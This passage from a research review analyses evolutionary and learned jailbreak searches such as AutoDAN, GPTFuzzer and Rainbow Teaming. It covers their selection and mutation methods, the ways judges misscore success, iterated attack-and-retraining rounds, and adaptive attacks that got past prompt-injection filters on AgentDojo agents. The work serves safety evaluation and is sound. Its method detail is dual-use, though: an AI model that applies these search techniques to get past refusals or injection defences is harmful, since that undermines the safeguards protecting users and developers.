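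*When LLM Meets DRL* allows a fairer comparison, because it ran AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer on the same requests with the same judge, GPT-4, and allowed at most 10,000 queries in total. Each method had a success rate of about 45% on Llama-2-7b-chat and 15% on the 70-billion-parameter version. GPTFuzzer reached only 10% on GPT-3.5, where Yu and colleagues had reported complete success with five templates. These two results don't contradict each other, because the requests, judge and query limit were all different, but they show how much a success rate depends on the experimental setup.

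The fall from 45% to 15% is a little surprising because *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the request set of the same name, found no relation between size and robustness within a model family. The paper compared 18 attack methods, including AutoDAN, on 33 models, and every attack had a low success rate on at least one model. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer each succeeded on under 1% of requests against two models specially trained to resist attacks, and on 30% to 34% against a third.

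### How much of the gain came from selection

The gains could have come from selection, good starting prompts, or the use of a capable language model to write the variants. Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN by adding one component at a time, which gives a first indication of how much each source contributed. The GPT-3.5 column shows results for prompts evolved on Llama 2.

| Version of AutoDAN | Success on Llama-2-7b-chat | Success on GPT-3.5 | Seconds per request |
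|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, generic starting prompt, synonym swaps | 27.3% | 30.2% | 838 |
| + hand-written jailbreak as starting prompt | 41.5% | 45.4% | 767 |
| + GPT-4 writes the variants | 56.2% | 61.9% | 723 |
| + word-level search | 60.8% | 65.8% | 715 |

On Llama 2, the hand-written jailbreak added 14 percentage points, GPT-4's rewriting 15 and the word-level search 5. Adding the components in a different order might have changed these gains. Each addition also made the search faster, because the search stops as soon as it succeeds.

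The first 27 points are harder to attribute to selection. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the generic prompt worked before the search altered it, or how often its variants would have worked if the program had picked parents at random. The 27% therefore combines the effects of selection, the starting prompt and the number of tries.

The 15-point gain from GPT-4 may also come partly from the starting prompts. GPT-4 had only a 1% chance of rewriting each prompt in any round of the search, so most of its influence probably came through the first population. A side experiment on 100 requests supports this. When random synonyms replaced GPT-4's rewriting in the first population, the plain version's success rate fell from 51% to 33%, a drop at least as large as GPT-4's full gain in the table.

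Yu and colleagues come closer to isolating selection. They first varied only the rule for choosing parents, then only the kinds of alteration. These runs all targeted Llama-2-7b-chat with the full set of 77 templates.

| How the program chose parents | Alterations allowed | Best template | Best five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | All five kinds | 37% | 55% |
| In turn | All five kinds | 29% | 59% |
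| By past success, with a bonus for rarely used templates | All five kinds | 55% | 81% |
| By tree search (the standard version) | All five kinds | 60% | 87% |
| By tree search | Merging only | 47% | 72% |
| By tree search | Lengthening only | 39% | 65% |
| By tree search | New text in the same style only | 37% | 55% |
| By tree search | Rephrasing only | 32% | 59% |
| By tree search | Shortening only | 23% | 49% |

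The tree search starts from the original templates and moves down through their descendants, favouring those with better records, but it sometimes stops early and picks an ancestor. It also gives less credit for successes far down a line of descent, so that one family of templates doesn't take over. The simpler rule based on past success lacked these protections. It concentrated on a few families and did slightly worse.

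Choosing parents by tree search instead of at random raised the best template's success rate from 37% to 60% of questions, and that of the best five from 55% to 87%. This is the clearest evidence in either paper that selection made a difference. The comparison probably understates selection's total effect, because the version with random parents also selected weakly, discarding every new template that failed on all 100 questions.

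When the same tree search could vary templates only by shortening them, the best template reached 23%, barely above the 20% for the best hand-written one. So selection achieved little without useful variants to choose from, and varied rewriting achieved much less when the program chose parents at random. Their effects depend on each other, as the Price equation would suggest, so no fixed share of the gain can be attributed to selection alone.

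Merging and lengthening did best of the five alterations, and both tend to produce long templates. Yu and colleagues wonder whether heavily trained models are more vulnerable to longer jailbreaks. That would fit Wolf and colleagues' theorem, in which a longer prompt can shift the model's behaviour more. It would also mean that part of the apparent benefit of recombination comes from length. In a later genetic search on GPT-4o-mini, *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) found that progress slowed without recombination and slowed further without mutation.

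When Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the best hand-written template five times without feedback, the rewrites did about as well as the hand-written templates. On the Llama 2 models, the five together worked for fewer than 20% of questions. But the transfer search could test about 270 templates with its 80,000 queries, rather than five, so this comparison also mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of more tries.

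A search can also learn from its results which alterations to make. *When LLM Meets DRL* used the same kinds of alteration as GPTFuzzer but trained a small neural network to choose which one to apply next. Genetic searches, according to the paper, make that choice at random. The new method succeeded on 52.5% of requests to Llama-2-70b-chat, compared with 15% for GPTFuzzer. It also used a different score during training, and its designers ran the comparison themselves, so the learned choice of alterations may not explain the whole difference. Still, a gap that large suggests that choosing alterations at random limited the earlier searches.

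The hand-written starting templates also limited the search. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, selection mostly improved on ideas people had already had. They acknowledge that the evolved templates often share expressions and structures with the hand-written ones, and that the search rarely finds a new pattern of attack.

Neither paper ran the most direct test, which would repeat the search with the same number of queries but pick parents and survivors at random. Similar tests elsewhere have had mixed results. *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) evolved neural networks to play video games and compared them with random search using about the same amount of computation. The genetic algorithm did better in all 13 games, and significantly better in nine. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), evolution and random search each won three of six tasks, which the paper attributes to an abundance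 of good candidates.

*HypoEvolve* (2026) is closer to the jailbreak searches because a language model writes the variants, which are scientific hypotheses about cancer. Choosing parents at random instead of by score, with nothing else changed, lowered the population's average score and the score of its weakest member. But an attacker cares about the best member, which can score well even when the average is low.

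If the effect of selection depends on how common working prompts are, selection should have mattered least on Vicuna-7b, where even hand-written prompts often worked, and most on the questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had refused under all 77 templates. *Open Sesame* would have been the cleanest test, since it used no human prompts or language model that could have contributed to its success. Its success rates hardly changed when Lapid and colleagues tripled the population, and with it the number of queries. Under its lenient scoring, working strings may have been common enough for random sampling to find them too.

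## Rainbow Teaming: a diverse archive and a retrained model

Unlike AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, Rainbow Teaming includes a control search that keeps its best prompts but doesn't use them to produce new ones. Rainbow Teaming also retrained the target model on the prompts it found, then attacked the retrained model, so the safeguard changed as well as the prompts.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) built the search in *Rainbow Teaming* for diagnosis and safety training. They argue that the method is a poor tool for attackers because it takes a lot of computing power and rarely produces a prompt for one specific request. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), Samvelyan adds that the method helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

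### One prompt per cell

The archive is a grid of 100 cells, each holding the best prompt so far for one of ten categories of harm, such as fraud, and one of ten styles of attack, such as role play. The first prompts come from a language model rather than a collection of human jailbreaks, although the researchers wrote examples of each style by hand to guide the rewriting.

The search creates new prompts for one cell by rewriting prompts from another. The program picks a parent prompt uniformly at random from the archive, then picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. Llama 2 70B rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the destination's category of harm and then to fit its style. If the result is too similar to the parent, the program discards it. Otherwise the target model answers it, and Llama 2 70B, acting as judge, compares this answer with the one that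 the destination's current prompt produced. If the judge finds the new answer more unsafe, the new prompt replaces the current one.

An effective prompt is no more likely than a weak one to become a parent in any one step, but it stays in its cell longer and so has more chances to be chosen. The comparison also reduces the problem of flat scores, because one evasive answer can be slightly worse than another, and the search can keep improving a cell after its prompt already works.

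After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, as judged by GPT-4. The larger Llama 2 models did no better, with attack success rates of at least 90%. Each iteration handled a batch of prompts, usually 16, so a full run produced about 32,000 candidates, or 320 per cell.

The 92% isn't comparable with AutoDAN's 60.8% on Llama 2, because AutoDAN had to get answers to 520 fixed requests, whereas Rainbow Teaming can fill a cell with any request of the right kind that the model answers. The search did much worse when Samvelyan and colleagues fixed the requests. They generated 1,000 prompts for the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another standard test set, and gave each prompt four chances. The benchmark's own classifier counted eight prompts as successful, covering seven requests.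 Llama Guard, a more lenient safety classifier in this test, counted 66 prompts, covering 41 requests. PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites a prompt in response to the target's refusals, did worse on both counts. With the same rewriting model and 2,000 prompts, it had one success by the first count and 14 by the second. Automatic scoring may overstate Rainbow Teaming's success elsewhere too, since human experts accepted fewer of its prompts in a separate cybersecurity test than the software did.

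An early Llama 2 system prompt that stressed safety made the search less successful but did not stop it. The attack success rate on the 7B model fell from 92% to 51%, as judged by GPT-4. Meta had already withdrawn that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

The evolved prompts worked on other models about half as often, on average, as on the model they had evolved on, but the rate varied widely between pairs of models. Prompts evolved on Llama 2 worked 64% of the time on Mistral, while prompts evolved on Mistral worked only 1% of the time on Llama 2. Prompts evolved on Llama 3 worked 66% of the time on GPT-4o. AutoDAN's prompts had shown the same asymmetry, probably for the same reason.

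### What inheritance added

In the first of two baselines, the rewriting model writes every candidate from scratch rather than from a parent prompt. The judge still keeps the better prompt in each cell, and Samvelyan's thesis describes the baseline as otherwise identical to the full search. The baseline therefore performs only the culling that Godfrey-Smith distinguished from full evolution.

The full search did better on Llama 2-chat 7B than the version that didn't reuse earlier prompts, so reuse helped beyond what extra tries alone achieved. Samvelyan and colleagues plot this result without stating the figures, but they do give figures for a parallel experiment that searched for trivia questions a model would get wrong. In that experiment, the full search reached an average fitness of 0.91 and filled 97% of the grid, compared with 0.79 and 90% without reuse. If the jailbreak results follow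 the same pattern, which is far from certain, reuse gives a moderate advantage over a baseline that already does quite well.

The second baseline, which allows inheritance but only within the same cell, also did worse than the full search. A prompt that works for one kind of harm may need only small changes to work for another, but this baseline has to discover the same idea separately in each cell. If the program still picked parents with equal chances, it also could no longer concentrate on weak cells, because each new prompt stayed in its parent's cell.

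Neither baseline isolates the effect of selection. In terms of Price's equation, writing from scratch sets the inherited fraction h to zero, which removes the effect of selection but also any improvement from repeated rewriting alone. Separating the two would require a third version that passes text between cells as usual but ignores the judge when deciding which prompt to keep.

Inheritance can also fill the archive with near-copies, so the similarity filter discards about 24% of rewrites for being too close to their parents. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched the filter off, success rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the archive's prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 means complete overlap. Because the categories aren't mutually exclusive, one very effective prompt could spread through many cells with minor changes. That might not matter to an attacker, but it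 would leave a developer with many examples of a single weakness.

### RainbowPlus

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts. A safety classifier scores each candidate separately, and any that passes a threshold joins the cell without displacing another. Against Ministral-8B, this produced about 10,400 prompts, compared with a maximum of 100 in the original design, and measured diversity was about the same.

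Dang and colleagues compared RainbowPlus with their own run of Rainbow Teaming on four models, with six sets of starting prompts. Counting only the best-scoring prompt from each cell, they found that RainbowPlus succeeded between 66% and 97% of the time, and Rainbow Teaming between 3% and 64%. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because they used a rewriting model with 3 billion parameters, where the original Rainbow Teaming used one with 70 billion, and ran half as many iterations. RainbowPlus also chose its prompts with a small version of Llama Guard, and a larger version measured success. Samvelyan and colleagues had tried this kind of scoring in Rainbow Teaming, replacing the judge's comparisons with Llama Guard's score. Success rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4, and the archive almost stopped changing once the scores reached their maximum.

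On the 400 fixed requests in HarmBench, RainbowPlus had an average success rate of 81.1% across 12 models, slightly ahead of AutoDAN-Turbo (77.2%), a method with a preliminary learning phase. RainbowPlus's results varied widely by model, with success rates of 79% on the old Llama 2 7B, 29% on GPT-4o mini and 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano, where AutoDAN-Turbo reached 20.5%.

The HarmBench result barely tests evolution, because Dang and colleagues allowed only 400 iterations, the same as the number of requests. They acknowledge that this left the search little opportunity to build on earlier prompts, and they suggest that this is why it did poorly on GPT-4.1 Nano. If so, building on earlier prompts matters most on resistant models. The five-change example also suggests this, but a comparison of two quite different methods is weak evidence for it.

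### Retraining the target

Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 archives and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate of these prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The training also helped against a different attack method, PAIR, whose success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to zero. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, and a rating of the model's helpfulness barely changed. None of these tests directly measured how often the model refused harmless requests.

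They then ran a new search against the retrained model. After 2,000 iterations, 39% of the archive's prompts worked.

The 0.3% and the 39% measure different things. The 300 held-out prompts had survived selection because they worked on the old model, and no search had adapted them to the new one. The 0.3% therefore shows that the training carried over to unseen prompts from the same source, and it is a reasonable guide to what would happen if someone reused the old prompts. The new search tested every candidate on the retrained model and kept the ones that did best against it. The 39% shows how many kinds of prompt an attacker could still find with many queries. The fair comparison is with the 92% that the same search reached before the training.

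Repeated tries could explain the difference even without selection. After the similarity filter, a run tests roughly 240 candidates per cell. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of working, about 38% of cells (1 − 0.998^240) would contain at least one success. A model can therefore refuse nearly every prompt in a fixed test and still fail in more than a third of the cells. Samvelyan and colleagues did not repeat the no-inheritance baseline on the retrained model, so it is unknown whether selection helped the second search.

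Rainbow Teaming predicts that further rounds of searching and training would make the model more robust, but does not test this. The method contributed to Llama 3's safety work and still reached a 92% attack success rate against Llama 3-Instruct 8B, but this is weak evidence against the prediction without knowing how heavily Meta trained on such prompts.

### Several rounds of attack and retraining

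Several studies from 2026 alternate attack and defence over more rounds than Rainbow Teaming, but they use different attackers, targets and measures, so they test its designers' expectation only indirectly. Most often, attack success falls sharply in the first round or two, then falls more slowly or stops falling.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) alternately trained an attacker and its target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for three rounds. The attacker is a language model that learns by reinforcement which rewrites of a harmful request get useful answers. In each round, it trained against the latest version of the target, and the target then trained on the attacks that had worked. The researchers also tested each version of the target with five attacks not used in training, including AutoDAN and PAIR. They scored answers with StrongREJECT, which gives zero for a refusal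 and up to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer.

| Round | Mean score of the five outside attacks | Share of the trained attacker's prompts not refused | Mean score of the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.479 | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | 0.272 | 51% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 76% | 0.22 |

The outside attacks lost about 0.21 in the first round, 0.11 in the second and 0.05 in the third. PAIR, which adjusts to the target's refusals, remained the strongest of them. The trained attacker got past refusal more often in each round but obtained worse answers. Counting every non-refusal as a jailbreak would have made the defence appear to be failing. Measured by the quality of the answers, the attacker lost half its effectiveness between the first two rounds and very little after that.

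Some of the defender's improvement may come from refusing more readily in general, the shift that Gupta and Tanwisuth measured as a lower c. After the first round, the model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it complied with only 44% of 250 harmless prompts designed to look unsafe. It complied with only 8% of harmless questions about games and fiction. Its score on a general conversation test also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

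Markasserithodi and colleagues also provide evidence for training on varied attacks. When they trained the same model on prompts from PAIR instead, PAIR's score on one set of requests fell by 87%, but AutoDAN's fell by only 13%. Training on their own attacker's prompts cut PAIR's score by 28% and AutoDAN's by 51%. A large improvement against the attack used in training therefore does not reliably predict how well a model will do against others.

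Two more studies found a plateau. *FORK* (2026) updated a guardrail and its attackers four times each, then tested every version of one against every version of the other. Averaged over the attackers, attack success within five attempts fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first guardrail update and 32.7% after the second. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Both sides were still changing during the plateau, and each new attacker gained about 2 to 5 percentage points on the guardrail it faced. These figures all come from the 65 training cases. *EvoDefense* (2026) compared one, two, five and ten rounds and found that the defense improved most in the second. PAIR's success on Qwen-7B-chat, for example, fell from 8.1% to 2.8%. Further rounds helped little, and AutoDAN-Turbo's success on the same model rose from 4.4% after two rounds to 6.6% after five.

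*RvB* (2026) stopped after four rounds, while its defence was still improving. By then, its guardrails blocked 45% of attacks, up from zero. The later guardrails were also better at blocking attacks from earlier rounds.

*CoDeL* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AI agents, reports the most encouraging result for defenders. Over ten rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. Two control runs show that the outcome depends on which side can adapt. When the attacks came from a fixed set, the success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds. When only the attacker could change, it rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. A defence that has beaten a fixed set of attacks may therefore be much less secure than it looks.

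In one experiment, retraining hardly helped. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes rounds in which the attacker trains twice and the defender then learns to refuse the attacks that worked. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed this kind of training for 12 rounds. By the end, 57% to 65% of attacks succeeded, about the same as against a defender that never changed (51% to 67%). Training had moved the defender towards refusal in every recent example checked, but the attacks had become less varied. The share that used a hypothetical framing rose from 16% to 56% in the first six rounds, and a defender trained mostly on one kind of attack may learn little about the others. The result comes from a single run, and in a variant labelled "half step" only 25% to 35% of attacks succeeded at the end, so the training settings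 matter a great deal.

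## How success was scored

The genetic algorithm selects prompts that the judge scores highly. If the judge sometimes accepts useless answers, the search copies the prompts that produce them along with the prompts that work, and the reported success rate counts both.

Price's equation separates a rise in average score into real improvement and judge error. Suppose a prompt's score is s = t + e, where t is how well the prompt works and e is the judge's error, and the search copies each prompt in proportion to its score. With perfect copying, the average of t rises by Cov(s, t)/s̄ and the average of e by Cov(s, e)/s̄, where s̄ is the average score. If t and e are uncorrelated and t has three times the variance of e, a quarter of the measured improvement is error. This applies only to errors that offspring inherit, such as those from a style of answer that the judge regularly scores wrongly.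 A one-off error doesn't pass to the next generation, but it can still end a search early or decide which prompt wins.

For example, one version of Rainbow Teaming selected prompts by Llama Guard's score. It improved by that measure but not by GPT-4's, and Samvelyan and colleagues also found its prompts worse on inspection.

### Refusal phrases and trained judges

AutoDAN scores replies by checking them for a list of refusal phrases, which can misclassify both successes and refusals. A reply that answers the question and then warns that the act is illegal counts as a refusal, and pure nonsense counts as a success.

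When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether each reply essentially answered the question, AutoDAN's success rate rose slightly on Llama-2-7b-chat but fell from 98% to 92% on Vicuna-7b and from 98% to 94% on Guanaco-7b. The changes are small, but two scoring methods can produce similar totals while scoring many individual replies differently.

In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues compared automatic scoring with human judgment on 50 of Llama 2's replies to prompts from GCG, the gradient-based search. Five people judged whether each reply answered the request, and a majority said yes for seven. The phrase list also counted seven successes, but it agreed with the people on only 38 replies, so only one reply was a success by both measures. GPT-4 counted 12 and agreed with the people on 45, which means it found all seven real successes and added five false ones. GPT-3.5 did far worse, accepting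 37 replies. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues counted a success whenever the judging model's own content filter blocked the reply.

Yu and colleagues trained a classifier for GPTFuzzer instead. They put each of 100 questions into 77 hand-written templates, collected ChatGPT's replies, and labelled all 7,700 by hand, using 80% for training and 20% for validation. They counted a reply as a jailbreak if it gave the forbidden content, even with a warning, but not if it only adopted the requested role and withheld the content. They then compared five judges on the 1,540 validation replies.

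| Judge | Accuracy | Real jailbreaks accepted | Other replies wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% |
| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% |

These rates imply that about 35% of the replies were real jailbreaks. Phrase matching would have reported about 18%, roughly half that rate.

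Phrase matching greatly overstated success on other data. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully jailbroken. Phrase matching scored replies 0.48 too high on average. The difference probably comes from the kinds of reply in each set. ChatGPT often complied but attached a warning, and phrase matching misses such compliance. Many of the jailbreaks tested in the StrongREJECT paper instead produced replies that neither refused nor helped, which it counts as successes. No fixed correction can therefore turn a phrase-based success rate into the real one.

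### False successes in a long search

Even a good judge can mislead a search that makes many attempts. Suppose a model never really answers a certain request, and the judge wrongly accepts 2.7% of its replies, each independently of the others. The chance of at least one false success in 100 tries is then

1 − (1 − 0.027)^100 ≈ 94%

The chance of at least one false success passes 50% after about 25 tries. GPTFuzzer allows up to 500 tries in each single-question search, and by then a false success is practically certain. The search stops at the first reply the classifier accepts, so one classifier error is enough to record the question as jailbroken.

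GPTFuzzer's own results show that its classifier's errors on Llama 2 can't have been both that frequent and independent. When the search started from templates that had never worked, it failed on 25 of the 46 resistant questions, and the classifier rejected all 500 replies in each of those 25 searches. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate of 2.7%, the chance of that happening in any given search would be about one in a million.

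Classifier errors cluster on particular kinds of reply. Plain refusals are easy to recognise, and Llama 2 may have mostly given those. Replies in which the model plays a criminal but withholds the instructions are harder to judge, and a search that keeps altering role-play templates may produce more of them. Once the search finds a kind of reply that the classifier wrongly counts as a success, it can produce many false successes. The validation set can't show how often this happened, because Yu and colleagues held out questions but not templates, and all the replies came from ChatGPT. The classifier's error rate on Llama 2's replies to evolved templates could be well below or well above 2.7%.

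Testing each template on many questions gives some protection against classifier errors. If those errors are independent, a template that never works would get two or three false successes on 100 questions, and the best of 500 such templates would usually get eight or nine. GPTFuzzer's best evolved templates scored between 47 and 60. Independent errors at the measured rate can't explain those scores, but a template could score that high if its replies all misled the classifier in the same way.

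Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeated tries in their audit, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, without any jailbreak, 100 times each. They scored the replies with a phrase list, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model, Qwen3-30B, using StrongREJECT's rules, which require a specific and convincing answer. In a separate test with one try per request, all three methods found no successes. With 100 tries, the phrase list found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of requests, and Qwen3-30B for 50%.

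One of the researchers also read replies and informally estimated that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. If this one person's judgement is right, the phrase list wrongly counted 29 of the 50 requests as successes, but repetition alone still produced safeguard failures on the other 21. Some of the replies the list accepted were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

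### Human and automatic scores

Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity test used the same judging procedure to select prompts and to report the result. The prompts were designed to get insecure code or help with cyberattacks. Llama 2-chat 70B first analyzed each reply, and CodeLlama 34B then classified it as malicious or not. By this measure, every prompt in the final archives succeeded against all four target models. Human experts reviewed one run and judged fewer of its prompts successful.

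| Target model | Automatic score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 100% | 80% |

The two target models with the largest gap also acted as the judges. That may be a coincidence, since they were also the largest targets and the experts reviewed only one run. But the perfect score isn't surprising, because a search that keeps whatever its judge accepts, and is then scored by the same judge, will tend towards 100% whether or not the judge is right.

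In Rainbow Teaming's main safety experiments, the judge that compared prompts during the search did not score the final archives. Four of the researchers labelled 100 replies from those archives and judged 70% of them unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. The researchers agreed with each other on 83% of replies, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 81%. Some of this agreement could be due to chance, since two people who each marked 70% of replies unsafe at random would agree 58% of the time. Measured against the researchers' labels, GPT-4 showed no sign of exaggerating the success rate.

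An attempt counted as successful if the reply was unsafe, even if it was inaccurate or useless. So even perfect agreement with the human labels wouldn't show how much the replies would help an attacker.

### Jailbreaks that yield nothing useful

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure that help. They had tried to reproduce a result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic reportedly jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and found that the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark has 313 harmful requests with checkable answers that a person with internet access could write within an hour. A language model decides whether each reply refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

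(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that doesn't refuse but has the lowest rating on both counts scores zero, the same as a refusal.

StrongREJECT's scores were 0.01 higher on average than the 1,361 human ratings, and HarmBench's classifier did about as well. A judge that asked GPT-4 how harmful each reply was gave scores that were 0.21 too high on average. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, StrongREJECT's ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. The ranking from phrase matching had a correlation of −0.39, so it tended to place less useful jailbreaks above more useful ones. A search that relied on phrase matching alone could therefore have a rising success rate while its answers became less useful.

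Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks also make models less capable, a loss researchers now call the jailbreak tax. A bad answer from a safety-trained model could reflect partial refusal or lost ability, so they separated the two. First, they sent jailbroken versions of the harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer even without a jailbreak, so any difference in quality between jailbreaks had to come from its ability to answer. They then tested GPT-4o on 171 harmless multiple-choice questions, using the same 37 jailbreaks.

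In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to be the ones that most reduced the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's accuracy. PAIR and an attack based on persuasion were important exceptions that obtained useful answers. An attacker can also choose between methods, and taking the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each harmful request gave an average StrongREJECT score of at least 0.95 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. This again selects by the judge's own score, but judge error alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the judge gave an average of only 0.04 to replies that people had rated harmless.

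Prompts from AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer leave the request in readable language, so the loss may be smaller than for translations or ciphers. The prompts could still draw the model into a long performance that leaves less room for the answer. The judges in both papers checked whether a reply contained an answer, not whether the answer was correct, so the success rates can't show whether the loss is smaller.

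These experiments also don't establish that jailbreak prompts still reduce accuracy in current models. GPT-4o and Dolphin date from 2024 or earlier, and a more capable model might follow a complicated prompt with little loss of accuracy. The 2026 audit doesn't settle this either, because it targeted small models and had no test that separated ability from willingness.

### Which results hold up

In most of the earlier experiments, stricter scoring changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Nguyen and colleagues ran AutoDAN on the same 50 requests with all three of their judges. In each cell below, the first figure is for the unaltered requests and the second is for AutoDAN.

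| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% → 4% | 30% → 100% | 8% → 86% |
| Trained classifier | 0% → 0% | 4% → 4% | 0% → 16% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's rules | 0% → 0% | 24% → 64% | 0% → 46% |

AutoDAN's advantage was still large under StrongREJECT's rules, but it shrank from 70 to 40 percentage points on Vicuna and from 78 to 46 on Qwen3. The classifier showed no advantage on Vicuna, though it may miss harmful content inside a story. It gave zero to every reply obtained by an attack that wraps requests in science fiction, while Qwen3-30B counted 37% of them as successes.

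The Llama 2 results are harder to interpret. AutoDAN barely worked on that model by any measure, even the phrase list that had given Liu and colleagues 61%, so the choice of judge can't explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues had adapted the attacks to their own models and computing resources, and they warn against treating the results as a replication. Nobody has independently validated Qwen3-30B as a judge on these replies. Even the 40-point gain isn't all due to better prompts, because AutoDAN had a whole search while the unaltered requests had one try.

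Rankings of attacks are the least reliable results. Translation into rare languages ranked first of eight attacks under the phrase list, with 96% success, and last under StrongREJECT's rules, with 2.7%. The researchers reviewed 50 of Vicuna's replies, and in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English. AutoDAN's lead over GCG is also doubtful. GCG scored higher on all three models under the classifier, but when Qwen3-30B did the scoring, AutoDAN scored higher on Vicuna and Qwen3 and lower on Llama 2.

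The retraining result from Rainbow Teaming is much firmer, because the held-out prompts' success rate fell from 95% to 0.7% when scored by Llama Guard, and by almost the same amount when scored by GPT-4. The old safety-focused system prompt clearly cut success on the 7B model, but the size of the effect is uncertain because it was 41 percentage points when scored by GPT-4 and only 21 when scored by Llama Guard.

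GPTFuzzer used the same classifier to score the search that chose parents by tree search and the one that chose them at random, so an error that affected both equally would largely cancel out in the comparison. An error triggered by a trait that templates inherit would not, because stronger selection would also be better at finding templates that fool the classifier. The 23-point gain from tree search is large enough that it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Checking it would have taken fairly little work, because running the best template from each version on the 100 questions gives only 200 replies for people to read.

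## Tests of defended systems in 2025 and 2026

Most of the searches so far attacked models protected only by their own training. Deployed systems also have written safeguards and filters, and the developers of these defences often report blocking nearly every attack. An adaptive attack, which the attacker tunes to the defence, is a harder test.

### A search tuned to each defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They used a genetic algorithm against eight and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning against the other four. Reinforcement learning also adjusts to what worked, but it does so by updating the model's weights.

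All eight defences tested with the genetic search protect AI agents against prompt injection. The safeguard under test is therefore the agent's tendency to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads, rather than its refusal of harmful requests. The researchers took 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, messaging or travel tasks while an attacker tries to make it do something else. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one successful attack text within 800 queries.

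The population is a grid, as in Rainbow Teaming, that holds the best candidate so far for each combination of length and diversity. In each round, the program shows a language model a few earlier candidates, some strong and some random, with the target's responses to them. The model then writes eight new candidates, and a second language model scores each result from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues chose this graded score because a pass-or-fail score would make the search effectively random, which is the problem with flat scores in the five-change example.

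The table gives results for two of the four models tested. The "static" figure is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack, which uses the same text against every defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static → search | GPT-5 Mini: static → search | Median queries to first success (Gemini, GPT-5 Mini) | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 13, 58 | 74% |
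| Spotlighting (written) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 14, 74 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (written) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 14, 38 | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 30, 81 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 21, 45 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 22, 76 | 59% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 46, 82 | 39% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 20, 110 | 58% |

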